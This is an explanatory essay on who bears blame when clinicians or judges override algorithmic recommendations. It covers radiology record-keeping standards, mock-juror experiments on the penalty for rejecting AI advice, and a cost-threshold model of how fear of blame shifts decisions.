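# Accountability for overriding algorithmic recommendations, and the record of human reasons

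## What an override is and what each side leaves on record

Algorithms now recommend decisions in hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices, and in many of these places a person still makes the final decision. An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Most overrides probably pass without incident, but when one ends in harm, a patient, an employer or a court will want to know why the person rejected the recommendation. Accountability for overrides concerns who must explain the decision and what evidence they can use. The evidence tends to be lopsided because software routinely stores its output, while people rarely write down everything that influenced their decision.

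### A missed bleed

In a hypothetical case, a hospital scans the head of a man who has fallen down the stairs. Software analyses the images, puts the chance of bleeding inside the skull at 81%, and flags the scan as abnormal. A radiologist sees the flag, studies the bright spot the software marked, takes it for a harmless calcification, and reports the scan as normal. The man goes home. Two days later he collapses, and a review of the first scan confirms that the spot was blood.

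The 81% is a prediction, an estimate of how likely an outcome is. The flag is a recommendation because it proposes an action, which is to treat the scan as abnormal. Someone had to choose the cut-off that turns one into the other. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes specifications that let hospital systems exchange data. Its *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a standard for storing the output of imaging software, describes cut-offs inside the product, which the regulatory process may have fixed, and further ones that each hospital sets. In practice, predictions and recommendations can be hard to tell apart, since an imaging tool may output only a finding and leave the user to infer the action.

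The radiologist's report counts as an override because she had the authority to decide and had the flag in front of her when she did. IHE warns that some results may arrive after the radiologist has finished reading. A report written before the flag arrives may differ from the algorithm's result, but it doesn't override it. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021) addresses this by requiring the analysis to be complete and in the image archive before a human reader starts.

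She may have dismissed the flag because she had phoned the ward and learned that an older scan at another hospital showed the same spot. That would be private information, which is available to her but not to the algorithm, whether or not she can put it into words. Or the spot may have looked like calcium, in a way she had learned to recognise over twenty years of reading scans. That would be tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

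Private information and tacit knowledge can overlap. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one US health system for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. One family doctor imagined a tool flagging a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient, gets "a sense by talking to them" that the danger is not acute, and the patient then dies by suicide. The tool's flag is on file. The conversation is private information, because the tool had no access to it, and the sense the doctor got from it is at least partly tacit.

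That doctor was worried about liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear another legal sanction. Answerability is broader, because a person is answerable when others may properly demand her reasons, even if she is not at fault and owes nobody money. The radiologist becomes answerable as soon as the man's family asks about her report. If she relied on the older scan, her answer may be a good one, and perhaps nobody is liable. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a survey of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it between radiologist and manufacturer.

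### What the image archive keeps

When the hospital investigates, the software's result will probably be well documented. Under IHE's 2022 standard, a stored result includes the finding, the manufacturer, the model name, the software version, an identifier that changes whenever the maker updates the algorithm, and the date and time the analysis began. It normally references the images the software analysed, and it may include a saliency map, which shows which parts of the scan influenced the output. A confidence score is less certain to be included, because some models produce well-founded estimates of confidence and others produce none. In this case the investigator finds a suspected haemorrhage scored at 81%, with the time 02:14 and software version 3.2.

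The radiologist's report contains her name, the time she signed it and a sentence saying that the scan shows no acute abnormality. It does not mention the flag, and there is no record of the phone call or of how the spot looked. The record asymmetry is this difference between what the hospital stores about the machine's recommendation and what it stores about the person's reasoning.

The standard's list of settled questions includes how to capture a clinician's confirmation or contradiction of a result, and the answer reads "Out of Scope (but really important)". The narrow scope was deliberate. The file formats already allow a radiologist who reverses a finding to store a new result under her own name and link it to the original. That would preserve her conclusion but not her reasons for it.

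Radiologists open and store scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, and Parikh and Lexa report that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images there. They do not estimate how many. The Royal College of Radiologists requires that AI findings reach the same archive, but sending a result is not the same as keeping it. IHE leaves retention to local policy and lists what a hospital might take into account:

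- whether anyone viewed the result or referred to it in the report
- whether it was part of a billable activity
- whether it passed a threshold for confidence or severity
- what local medico-legal rules demand

One hospital might therefore keep the flag on the missed bleed indefinitely while another deletes it soon after the radiologist reports. Formats also differ, and according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some systems still rely on proprietary overlays or captured images of the output, which limits later analysis. The asymmetry is therefore only a tendency, and a hospital that discards its AI results may have little record of either side.

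The little evidence there is suggests that patients want the AI's output kept on record. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (2025), a survey about AI in the diagnosis of prostate cancer, every patient who responded thought the record should include it, and 110 of 130 wanted all of its details. Most patients (108 of 129) also wanted to know whether a second pathologist had agreed with the diagnosis.

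Parikh and Lexa write that some radiologists now add a statement to the report explaining why they rejected a finding they believe is a false positive. Doing so takes time, and Parikh and Lexa count it among the low-value chores that cause resentment and burnout.

If nobody writes such a statement, a later reader has to reconstruct the disagreement by comparing what the tool and the person each recorded. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) did this for 10,569 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that used DrAid, a tool that checks chest X-rays for 21 conditions and other findings. The study compared the tool's stored predictions with the radiologists' final reports. This kind of comparison can show that a radiologist left out a finding the tool had predicted, but it can't show her reasoning.

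A newer standard, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), published for trial use, gives each AI result a status: accepted, modified, rejected, unassessed, unable to assess, or added (for something the AI missed). It also records who made the assessment and when. The template has no field for a reason and does not permit extra fields. Rejecting a result triggers a note titled "Rejected for Quality Reasons", but the title is the same whether the radiologist relied on an earlier scan, relied on experience or was in a hurry to finish. Rejected results are then hidden from ordinary clinical view, although quality reviewers can still retrieve them.

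With this standard in place, the investigator of the missed bleed would learn that the radiologist rejected the flag at 02:31, and could rule out that she never saw it. But the standard would hardly improve traceability of reasons, the degree to which a later reviewer can find out why someone made a decision.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

A person can follow a recommendation or override it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong.

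| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Good outcome. Nothing prompts a review. | Error, visible if harm comes to light. The file shows person and machine in agreement. |
| **Person overrides it** | Error, visible if harm comes to light. The file shows a correct recommendation and a person who departed from it. | Good outcome. The override prevented an error, and usually nobody notices. |

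"Right" here means right about the facts as they later emerge. A radiologist can be careful and have good grounds but still override a correct flag, or can carelessly override a false one and look no worse for it. The missed bleed is an override of a correct recommendation. This is the only combination in which the stored output directly contradicts the person who caused the harm.

A missed disease is also more likely to be noticed as an error than a false alarm, because the disease tends to show up later. If the software wrongly flags a scan and the radiologist accepts the flag, the patient usually just has another scan, which is clear. Everyone is relieved, and few people would think to log the false alarm as a mistake.

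Figures for the overriding half of the table are scarce, but *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, comes close to providing them. It sorted disagreements between human readers and an AI by which was correct. Consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 of these (157 cancers the consultant missed and 17 false alarms the consultant raised), and the consultant was right in the other 145 (66 cancers the AI missed and 79 false alarms it raised). The AI was right more often in disagreements with junior residents, in 560 of 838.

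These figures count disagreements over a limited set of patients (the consultants' 319 readings concern only 145 women), so they do not give the rate of good and bad overrides in a working clinic. The researchers could sort the disagreements because they could check each reading against the true diagnosis, which a hospital usually cannot do on the day of the reading.

### Why a successful override is hard to see

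In a clinic, a consultant who dismisses one of the 79 false alarms sends a healthy woman home, and nothing further happens. The benefit of the override is the biopsy she avoids. The 66 cancers leave more of a record, because a diagnosis produces plenty of paperwork. Even so, the file looks like any other successful detection unless someone compares it with the AI's negative result, and that result has to exist. This is one reason it matters that IHE has software record explicitly that it looked for a condition and did not find it. Otherwise a reviewer could not tell a miss by the AI from a scan that the AI never analysed.

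Courts face a harder version of the problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him instead. The detention may have prevented a crime, or he may have stayed out of trouble if released, and the record looks the same either way. A later scan may test a radiologist's judgement, but no later evidence will show what this defendant would have done. A judge who releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining is fully exposed to blame, because a new offence makes the news, while nobody reports a year without one.

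The result is a badly skewed sample of overrides. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) gives an idea of the scale. Software compared its findings with the radiology reports on 25,104 chest X-rays from two centres and found discrepancies in 5,289 (21.1%). An external radiologist reviewed them all and identified 47 in which the report had omitted something clinically relevant. The other 5,242 either did not matter or were the software's mistakes.

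The 21.1% figure overstates real disagreement because some reports used loose phrases, such as "congestion", that did not spell out every finding, and the software counted these as discrepancies. In a sample of 529 discordant reports, 94 contained such wording. Also, a discrepancy is an override only if the radiologist had the software's output at hand. The proportions are still informative, because without the external review, the cases most likely to reach a complaints department would have come from the 47, and anyone who knew of human departures from AI only through complaints would conclude that nearly all were errors.

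That gap in knowledge seems to take fairly little time to fill, at least in radiology. The external radiologist reviewed all the cases in less than five hours, at about three seconds each. In draft guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to track how often humans and AI disagree and to assess the clinical impact, which would reveal at least some of the harmless and beneficial departures.

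### A stored output need not contain a reason

A person who overrides the software may leave no reasons on record, but the software doesn't leave any either. "Suspected haemorrhage, 81%" records what the software recommended, and a saliency map adds where in the image the output came from. Neither explains why that spot was classified as blood rather than calcium.

Sometimes the human could easily leave a better explanation than the software does. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025) describes an independent consultant's review of an AI's errors on chest X-rays. Common causes of false positives included the shadows of nipples, breasts and shoulder blades, and blood vessels seen end-on. A radiologist can write "nipple shadow", and any colleague can check it against the image. The software marks the same spot without a comparable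 explanation, and the paper notes that radiologists often struggle to understand the reasons for such outputs.

People who follow a recommendation may leave no reason either. If the radiologist had agreed with the flag, she would have reported a bleed, and nobody would have expected her to record why she believed the software. When a hospital uses IHE's 2025 assessment standard to monitor performance, reviewers document the incorrect results, and every other result can automatically count as accepted, whether someone checked it carefully or not at all.

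If the spot had been calcium after all and she had followed the flag, she would have sent the man by ambulance to a neurosurgical unit unnecessarily. The file would contain as little of her reasoning as it does now, but it would also contain a recommendation that matched her decision, and an investigator might well look no further.

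## How observers assign blame after an override

If the family of the man with the missed bleed sued the radiologist in the United States, a jury of people with no medical training would commonly decide whether she was negligent, that is, whether she failed to take the care the law expects of her profession. The jurors would know from the start that the man had a bleed and that the software had found it. Courts have decided few cases like this one, so most of the evidence about blame after an override comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

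### What legal scholars expected

The largest of these experiments test a prediction about negligence law. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through eight scenarios in which a physician uses an AI's advice. Courts measure physicians against the standard of care, roughly what competent colleagues would do for the same patient. Price and colleagues argued that physicians risk liability only if they depart from that standard and injure the patient as a result, whatever the AI advised. Under this argument, a physician who gives the usual treatment is safe even if the AI correctly advised something else, but giving an unusual treatment is a risk even if the AI recommended it.

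*4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes their conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". They regretted this, because a physician who only uses AI to confirm existing plans will gain little from it. According to the trade publication HealthExec, they also expected reliance on AI to become a legal defence for unusual treatment well before anyone faced liability for rejecting its advice.

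If they were right, the flag on the man's scan should hardly affect the radiologist's case. The jury would ask whether a competent radiologist could have read the spot as calcium, and the answer would be the same with or without the software.

### A chemotherapy dose, accepted or rejected

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the prediction on a sample of 2,000 US adults, using a case borrowed from Price and colleagues. In the case, a woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her physician either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose.

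That makes four versions of the story (a 2 × 2 design), and each participant read one. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame. Tobia and colleagues wanted to know which of four models the ratings would fit:

- **Follow standard care:** jurors blame unusual treatment, whatever the AI advised. This is the pattern Price and colleagues expected.
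- **Follow the AI:** jurors blame physicians who reject its advice, whatever the treatment.
- **Follow both:** each factor affects blame.
- **Discretion:** neither factor matters much, because jurors defer to the physician.

A larger team that included all three researchers later repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed a new sample of US adults in 2023 and added German adults and physicians from four German university hospitals. German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's.

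The table gives the average ratings. The first column of figures comes from the original experiment and the other three from the repeat.

| Version of the story | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises standard dose, physician accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advises nonstandard dose, physician accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 (printed as 60.07) |
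| AI advises nonstandard dose, physician rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advises standard dose, physician rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. The comparisons it reports between that group and the others fit a value of about 6.07.

The 2020 ratings show two separate effects. Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, both when the patient received the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) and when she received the nonstandard one (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether the physician followed or rejected the AI's advice. A physician who rejected standard advice lost both amounts, which produces the 1.90-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Rejecting nonstandard advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points, but giving the standard dose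 instead raised it by 0.68.

This fits the follow-both model. Price and colleagues were right that standard care protects a physician, but participants cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI. They even gave a higher rating to a physician who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose than to one who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues treat those two ratings as roughly equivalent because the difference, though statistically significant, fell below a threshold they had set in advance.

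Tobia and colleagues checked whether this average combined two groups, one that always sided with the AI and another that always sided with standard care. Two such groups should have produced two clusters of ratings when the AI's advice conflicted with standard care, but the ratings formed a single cluster. In addition, 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale.

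The US ratings were in the same order in 2023, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95% confidence interval for the later gap is 0.45 to 0.97. The rating question had changed slightly, and the public had seen a lot more of AI by then. Either might have reduced the gap, and the experiment can't show which did. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

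German adults gave more weight to standard care than to the AI's advice, while German physicians seemed to do the opposite. The physicians rated every decision more leniently than the public did, but they were no more forgiving of a colleague who rejected standard advice. Their ratings for accepting and rejecting that advice differed by 0.72 points, almost the same gap as the US public's. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model also describes the physicians. That seems too confident, because the effect of standard care was not statistically significant among the 248 physicians, and a model in which they simply favour following the AI fits about as well.

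### The missed bleed, with and without AI

The chemotherapy stories all include an AI, so they can't show whether accepting its advice lowers blame or rejecting it raises blame. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues ran an experiment with a no-AI comparison. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 participants judged two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

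One group read about a radiologist who worked without AI. For the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. In the case of the brain bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56% when there was no AI
- 50% when the AI also missed the bleed
- nearly 75% when the AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed

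The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same each time. The deviation penalty is how much worse a person fares after an error made against a recommendation than after the same error made in line with it. Here it was roughly 25 percentage points. Most of that seems to come from the disagreement, which raised the share by nearly 19 points compared with no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only about 6 points lower than with no AI.

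Telling participants about the AI's error rates reduced blame. When the AI had also missed the bleed, giving some participants its false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong) lowered the proportion siding with the patient from a half to about a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. The error rate of the software version that produced the flag might therefore be useful evidence for a radiologist in court, and hospitals that store the version number can look up the right figure.

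The same laboratory then varied how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the rest read that she had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

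When the case described a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when it described two. The second figure is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment without AI, so the extra reading may have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

It isn't clear why participants favored the radiologist who read the scan twice. She had done more work and had also formed her own view before the AI could influence it, and the experiment didn't test these separately. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the experiment did not examine participants' reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as a deliberate process and a single reading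 as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is odd here, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding.

### A penalty for defying, or cover for complying

Researchers were running similar experiments long before modern AI, using simpler decision aids. They disagree about where the gap comes from.

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, found that using a computer aid mostly protected doctors from blame. They gave 166 medical students and 154 other undergraduates a story in which a doctor makes a harmful error. The doctor either agreed with the aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or had no aid. Participants blamed the doctor less when he had agreed with or followed the aid. They blamed a doctor who defied it about as much as one who had no aid. In a smaller experiment with 59 undergraduates, participants judged a doctor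 who used an aid less harshly after a bad outcome and less favorably after a good one. Pezzo and Pezzo suggest that people assign some of the blame or credit to the aid.

In a US experiment by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002), real jurors considered a fictional lawsuit over a failed audit of a company's accounts. When the auditor's decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for not using it, and less responsible for following it when it turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to their judgements. Differences in how reliable participants believe an aid to be may help explain why the medical experiments disagree, though this is only one experiment in one profession.

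The most realistic of the early experiments is more reassuring for doctors who override. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow mailed a DVD of a staged malpractice trial to 1,000 US adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The trial concerned a possible case of appendicitis, and the aid was a score that adds up a patient's symptoms and signs. The eight versions of the trial varied whether the physician used the score, whether it was high or low, and whether the decision to operate fitted it. The outcome was equally bad in all of them.

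Their two accounts of the trial differ on the verdict. A conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reported that jurors were more likely to find against a physician who used the aid, got a high score and ignored it. The journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), concluded that using the aid did not affect the verdict. It reported that jurors cared whether the decision to operate fitted the patient's symptoms, with or without a score. In both accounts, among jurors who had already found against the physician, those judging a physician who had defied the aid wanted a harsher penalty. The journal article probably deserves more weight because it is later and fuller. On its account, defying the aid made jurors angrier but no more likely to find the physician at fault.

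The protection professionals get from following an algorithm's advice also depends on jurors being able to put some of the blame on the machine. In a lawsuit they can't, because an AI is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, much of its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI. None of the cases involved a professional overriding advice, but the result suggests that the defense "the software missed it too" may protect a radiologist less in court than in a questionnaire.

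### Defying advice from a person

The deviation penalty may have little to do with machines if people penalise departures from any advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or to share, written by either a person or GPT-4, and others read no advice. A separate group of 633 US adults then saw the choices and could spend up to 20 points to punish each person, who lost three points for every point spent.

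People who kept everything were punished most when they had gone against advice to share, receiving an average of 6.12 punishment points. The average was 5.41 for those who had read no advice and 4.34 for those who had followed advice to be selfish.

Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference. People who acted selfishly despite advice to share drew 6.21 points when a person had written the advice and 6.03 when the AI had. For those who followed selfish advice, the figures were 4.35 and 4.33. The experiment had about a 91% chance of detecting a difference of one point, so a large effect of the source is unlikely, at least in a task like this.

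Participants also punished people slightly more for sharing after advice to be selfish than for sharing after advice to share. The difference was only half a point, compared with 1.78 points for selfish choices, but it is strange that rejecting bad advice and acting generously led to any extra punishment. Leib and colleagues conclude that people reward compliance and punish defiance to some extent, but that how selfish the behaviour is matters much more.

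Participants in the study held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but did not punish them more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly reports that when something went morally wrong, people held a human who worked with an AI more responsible than one who worked with another human. The paper proposes that perceived autonomy explains the difference.

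### Why a rejected recommendation attracts blame

Part of the explanation may lie in how people imagine things turning out differently. In their norm theory, published in 1986, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued that people react to an event by comparing it with the alternatives that come easily to mind, and that an unusual action is easier to imagine undoing than a routine one. In one of their examples, two drivers pick up hitchhikers who rob them. The first driver often picks up hitchhikers and the second almost never does. Most people expect the second driver to feel more regret, although both suffered the same loss.

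When a radiologist rejects a recommendation, jurors don't need to work out what else the radiologist could have done, because the software proposed it in writing before the patient went home. Norm theory makes it plausible that such an easily imagined alternative increases blame, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. It also can't explain all of the results. In the experiment with two readings, the flag was the same for both groups, so jurors could imagine the same better outcome, yet the share who sided with the patient was 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

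Observers may also see rejecting the recommendation as abnormal in itself. Tobia and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked participants whether most physicians would have made the same decision. The answers followed the same pattern as the ratings of reasonableness. Participants apparently thought that rejecting standard advice was uncommon as well as unreasonable, though they may have called it uncommon because they disapproved of it. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, a study of US judges and auditors, starts from the similar hypothesis that judges may treat a firm's decision aid as a guide to what auditors normally do.

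If observers blame an override because it is unusual, the penalty should grow as AI becomes more common, as Tobia and colleagues predicted. The smaller US gap in 2023 doesn't support that prediction, but it isn't a fair test because both versions of the story described the AI as a routine part of the hospital's work.

Another candidate is hindsight. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed outcome bias by asking people to rate decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. People rated a decision as worse if it had ended badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information.

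Training does not stop people from judging a decision by its outcome. Doctors surveyed for *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (2019) were in some cases markedly more critical of identical care when the patient died. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, describe outcome effects as robust in lawsuits against auditors.

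Radiologists are especially vulnerable to blame. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors who can see an abnormality once someone points it out are hard to convince that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. In the case of the missed bleed, the software had pointed out the bleed before the harm occurred.

Outcome bias alone can't explain the deviation penalty in these experiments. The patient suffers the same harm whether or not the physician follows the AI, so outcome bias should raise blame in both cases. Hindsight could explain the difference only in combination with the recommendation, perhaps because a warning on file makes the harm look easier to foresee. Asking mock jurors how likely the harm had seemed beforehand would help test this.

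In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) asked 730 UK adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program suggested a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either ordered the test or didn't. Participants gave their opinions before and after learning the outcome. When the test was non-invasive, they were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 100-point scale, with a doctor who followed the suggestion than with one who didn't. They gave these ratings before learning the diagnosis, so hindsight cannot explain the difference.

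Participants then learned the patient's diagnosis. The advantage of following the program was about 17 points if the disease was not serious and about 31 if it was. A serious outcome made rejecting the program's advice look worse, but participants disliked rejection even when the disease was not serious. People who were more worried about the symptoms also reacted more strongly, which may matter for a jury that has just heard about a man collapsing at home.

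These ratings measure satisfaction, not blame, and the patient came to no lasting harm even when the doctor skipped the test. The study also didn't include a version in which a doctor skipped the test without a suggestion from a program, so participants may simply have disliked a doctor who seemed less thorough.

Finally, people may overrate the machine. Bernstein favours this explanation, saying that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect". It has the most direct experimental support of the four, because researchers have varied what participants knew about a tool's accuracy and found that blame changed too. Lowe and colleagues found that overriding an unreliable aid carried almost no penalty, and in the radiology experiment, telling participants the error rates reduced blame.

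Even so, overrating the machine does not easily explain one of the radiology results. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning its false omission rate made participants more lenient. A low rate would mean that the AI's all-clears were nearly always right, which should have raised their opinion of the AI. They may have concluded that a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI missed must have been hard to see. Leib and colleagues also found much the same penalty for ignoring human advice, which suggests that overrating the machine is not the complete explanation.

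### When the rejected advice was right

A problem with the chemotherapy experiment limits how far its results generalise. Tobia and colleagues point out that physicians in their stories who rejected the AI's advice rejected correct advice, while those who accepted it accepted advice that was wrong for the patient. Because every override was therefore a mistake, participants may have objected to the physician defying the AI, or to the physician passing up a treatment that would have worked.

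In a yes-or-no case like the missed bleed, it is impossible to tell whether observers blame the radiologist for the override itself or for missing the chance to avoid harm. If she wrongly says there is no bleed and the software disagreed, the software must have been right. In a choice between treatments, both the physician and the software can be wrong, so an experimenter could tell participants that the rejected dose would have harmed the patient just as badly. If participants still blamed the physician more for rejecting it, they would be objecting to the override itself. If the extra blame disappeared, they would have been objecting to the missed chance.

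The focus on harm also makes overriding look riskier than it may be. Tobia and colleagues note that a physician's overall risk of liability depends on both how likely harm is and how likely a jury is to blame the physician if harm occurs. Their experiment measures only the jury's likelihood of blame. A physician with good reason to think the recommendation is dangerous may be legally safer overriding it, because the patient may then avoid injury and have no reason to sue.

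The chemotherapy participants also heard no rival experts. In a real trial, the radiologist's lawyers could call an expert to testify that the spot looked like calcium, and the family's lawyers could call another to disagree. Jurors would also discuss the case, while participants in these online studies answered alone. Arkes and colleagues used a filmed trial, which is closer to a courtroom, and in their journal article defying the aid did not change the verdict. The fuller evidence may have weakened the effect, or a symptom score may impress people less than an AI does.

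The participants whose answers counted may also have been unusually attentive. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks. In the repeat, only 1,202 of 2,291 US participants remained in the analysis. Real jurors don't have to pass such checks, although lawyers explain the case to them. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have less experience with lawsuits than the experts German courts appoint.

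Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The experiments are still relevant to those cases, because lawyers negotiate based on what a jury would probably do.

### Would a written reason help?

The radiologist may have dismissed the flag because of the older scan, but the file doesn't include that reason. These experiments don't show whether jurors would have blamed her less if it did, because none of them varied whether the person had documented a reason for the override. No published experiment seems to have done so, although a thorough search might find one.

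The closest study, *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021), examined judgments of physicians who chose not to consult an available aid, rather than physicians who overrode one. Participants rated the physician lower if the reason was distrust of the aid but, to the researchers' surprise, higher if the reason was a belief that the aid would only repeat what the physician already knew. Participants learned these reasons from the story, so the experiment did not test whether a note written at the time is more convincing than an explanation given later in court.

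It does suggest that the content of a reason matters. A jury can check a reason like "Unchanged from a scan two years ago", but "I don't trust this software" may do the radiologist more harm than giving no reason, even if her distrust is well founded.

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study of ten physicians about AI systems that explain their output, describes one who worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. The worry is reasonable, because a note about the older scan would show that the radiologist had thought about the flag but would also prove that she had seen it.

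## How the fear of blame changes decisions

A physician who fears blame for rejecting an AI's advice can follow it instead, but some of the physicians whom Stroud and colleagues interviewed in early 2022 thought this would give them little protection from blame. One psychiatrist thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

Fear of blame pushes people to follow a recommendation only if they expect a deviation penalty, meaning more blame for overriding it than for following it. The interviews were about hypothetical tools, so they can't show how often doctors give in to this pressure. Other researchers have worked out how it would affect decisions and have looked for signs of it in courts, detention centres and tennis matches.

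### Two errors and a penalty

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. Its main example is a judge who must detain or release a defendant before trial. She can err by detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or by releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear in court.

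Detention can seriously harm the defendant. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes Keith White, a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Suppose that wrongly detaining someone costs 1 and wrongly releasing someone costs 3. If the judge thinks the defendant will cause trouble with probability p, releasing him has an expected cost of 3p and detaining him has an expected cost of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/4. That is her decision threshold, the probability of a bad outcome at which the better choice switches from one action to another. She should release defendants below 25% and detain those above it. More generally, if D is the cost of a wrongful detention and R the cost of a wrongful release:

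threshold = D / (D + R)

Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention. This can affect the judge in two ways. The recommendation may tell her something, because the algorithm has found patterns in many past cases, and she should adjust her estimate of the risk accordingly. It may also make one of the mistakes more expensive for her personally. If she releases the defendant against the advice and he commits a crime, she bears a deviation penalty, P, on top of the ordinary cost:

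threshold = D / (D + R + P)

With a penalty of 2, her threshold falls from 1/4 to 1/6. If she hears the recommendation, questions the defendant and concludes that the risk is 20%, her estimate is above the new threshold but below the old one.

| | Expected cost without the penalty | Expected cost with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1.0 |
| **Detain** | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
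| **Cheaper choice** | Release | Detain |

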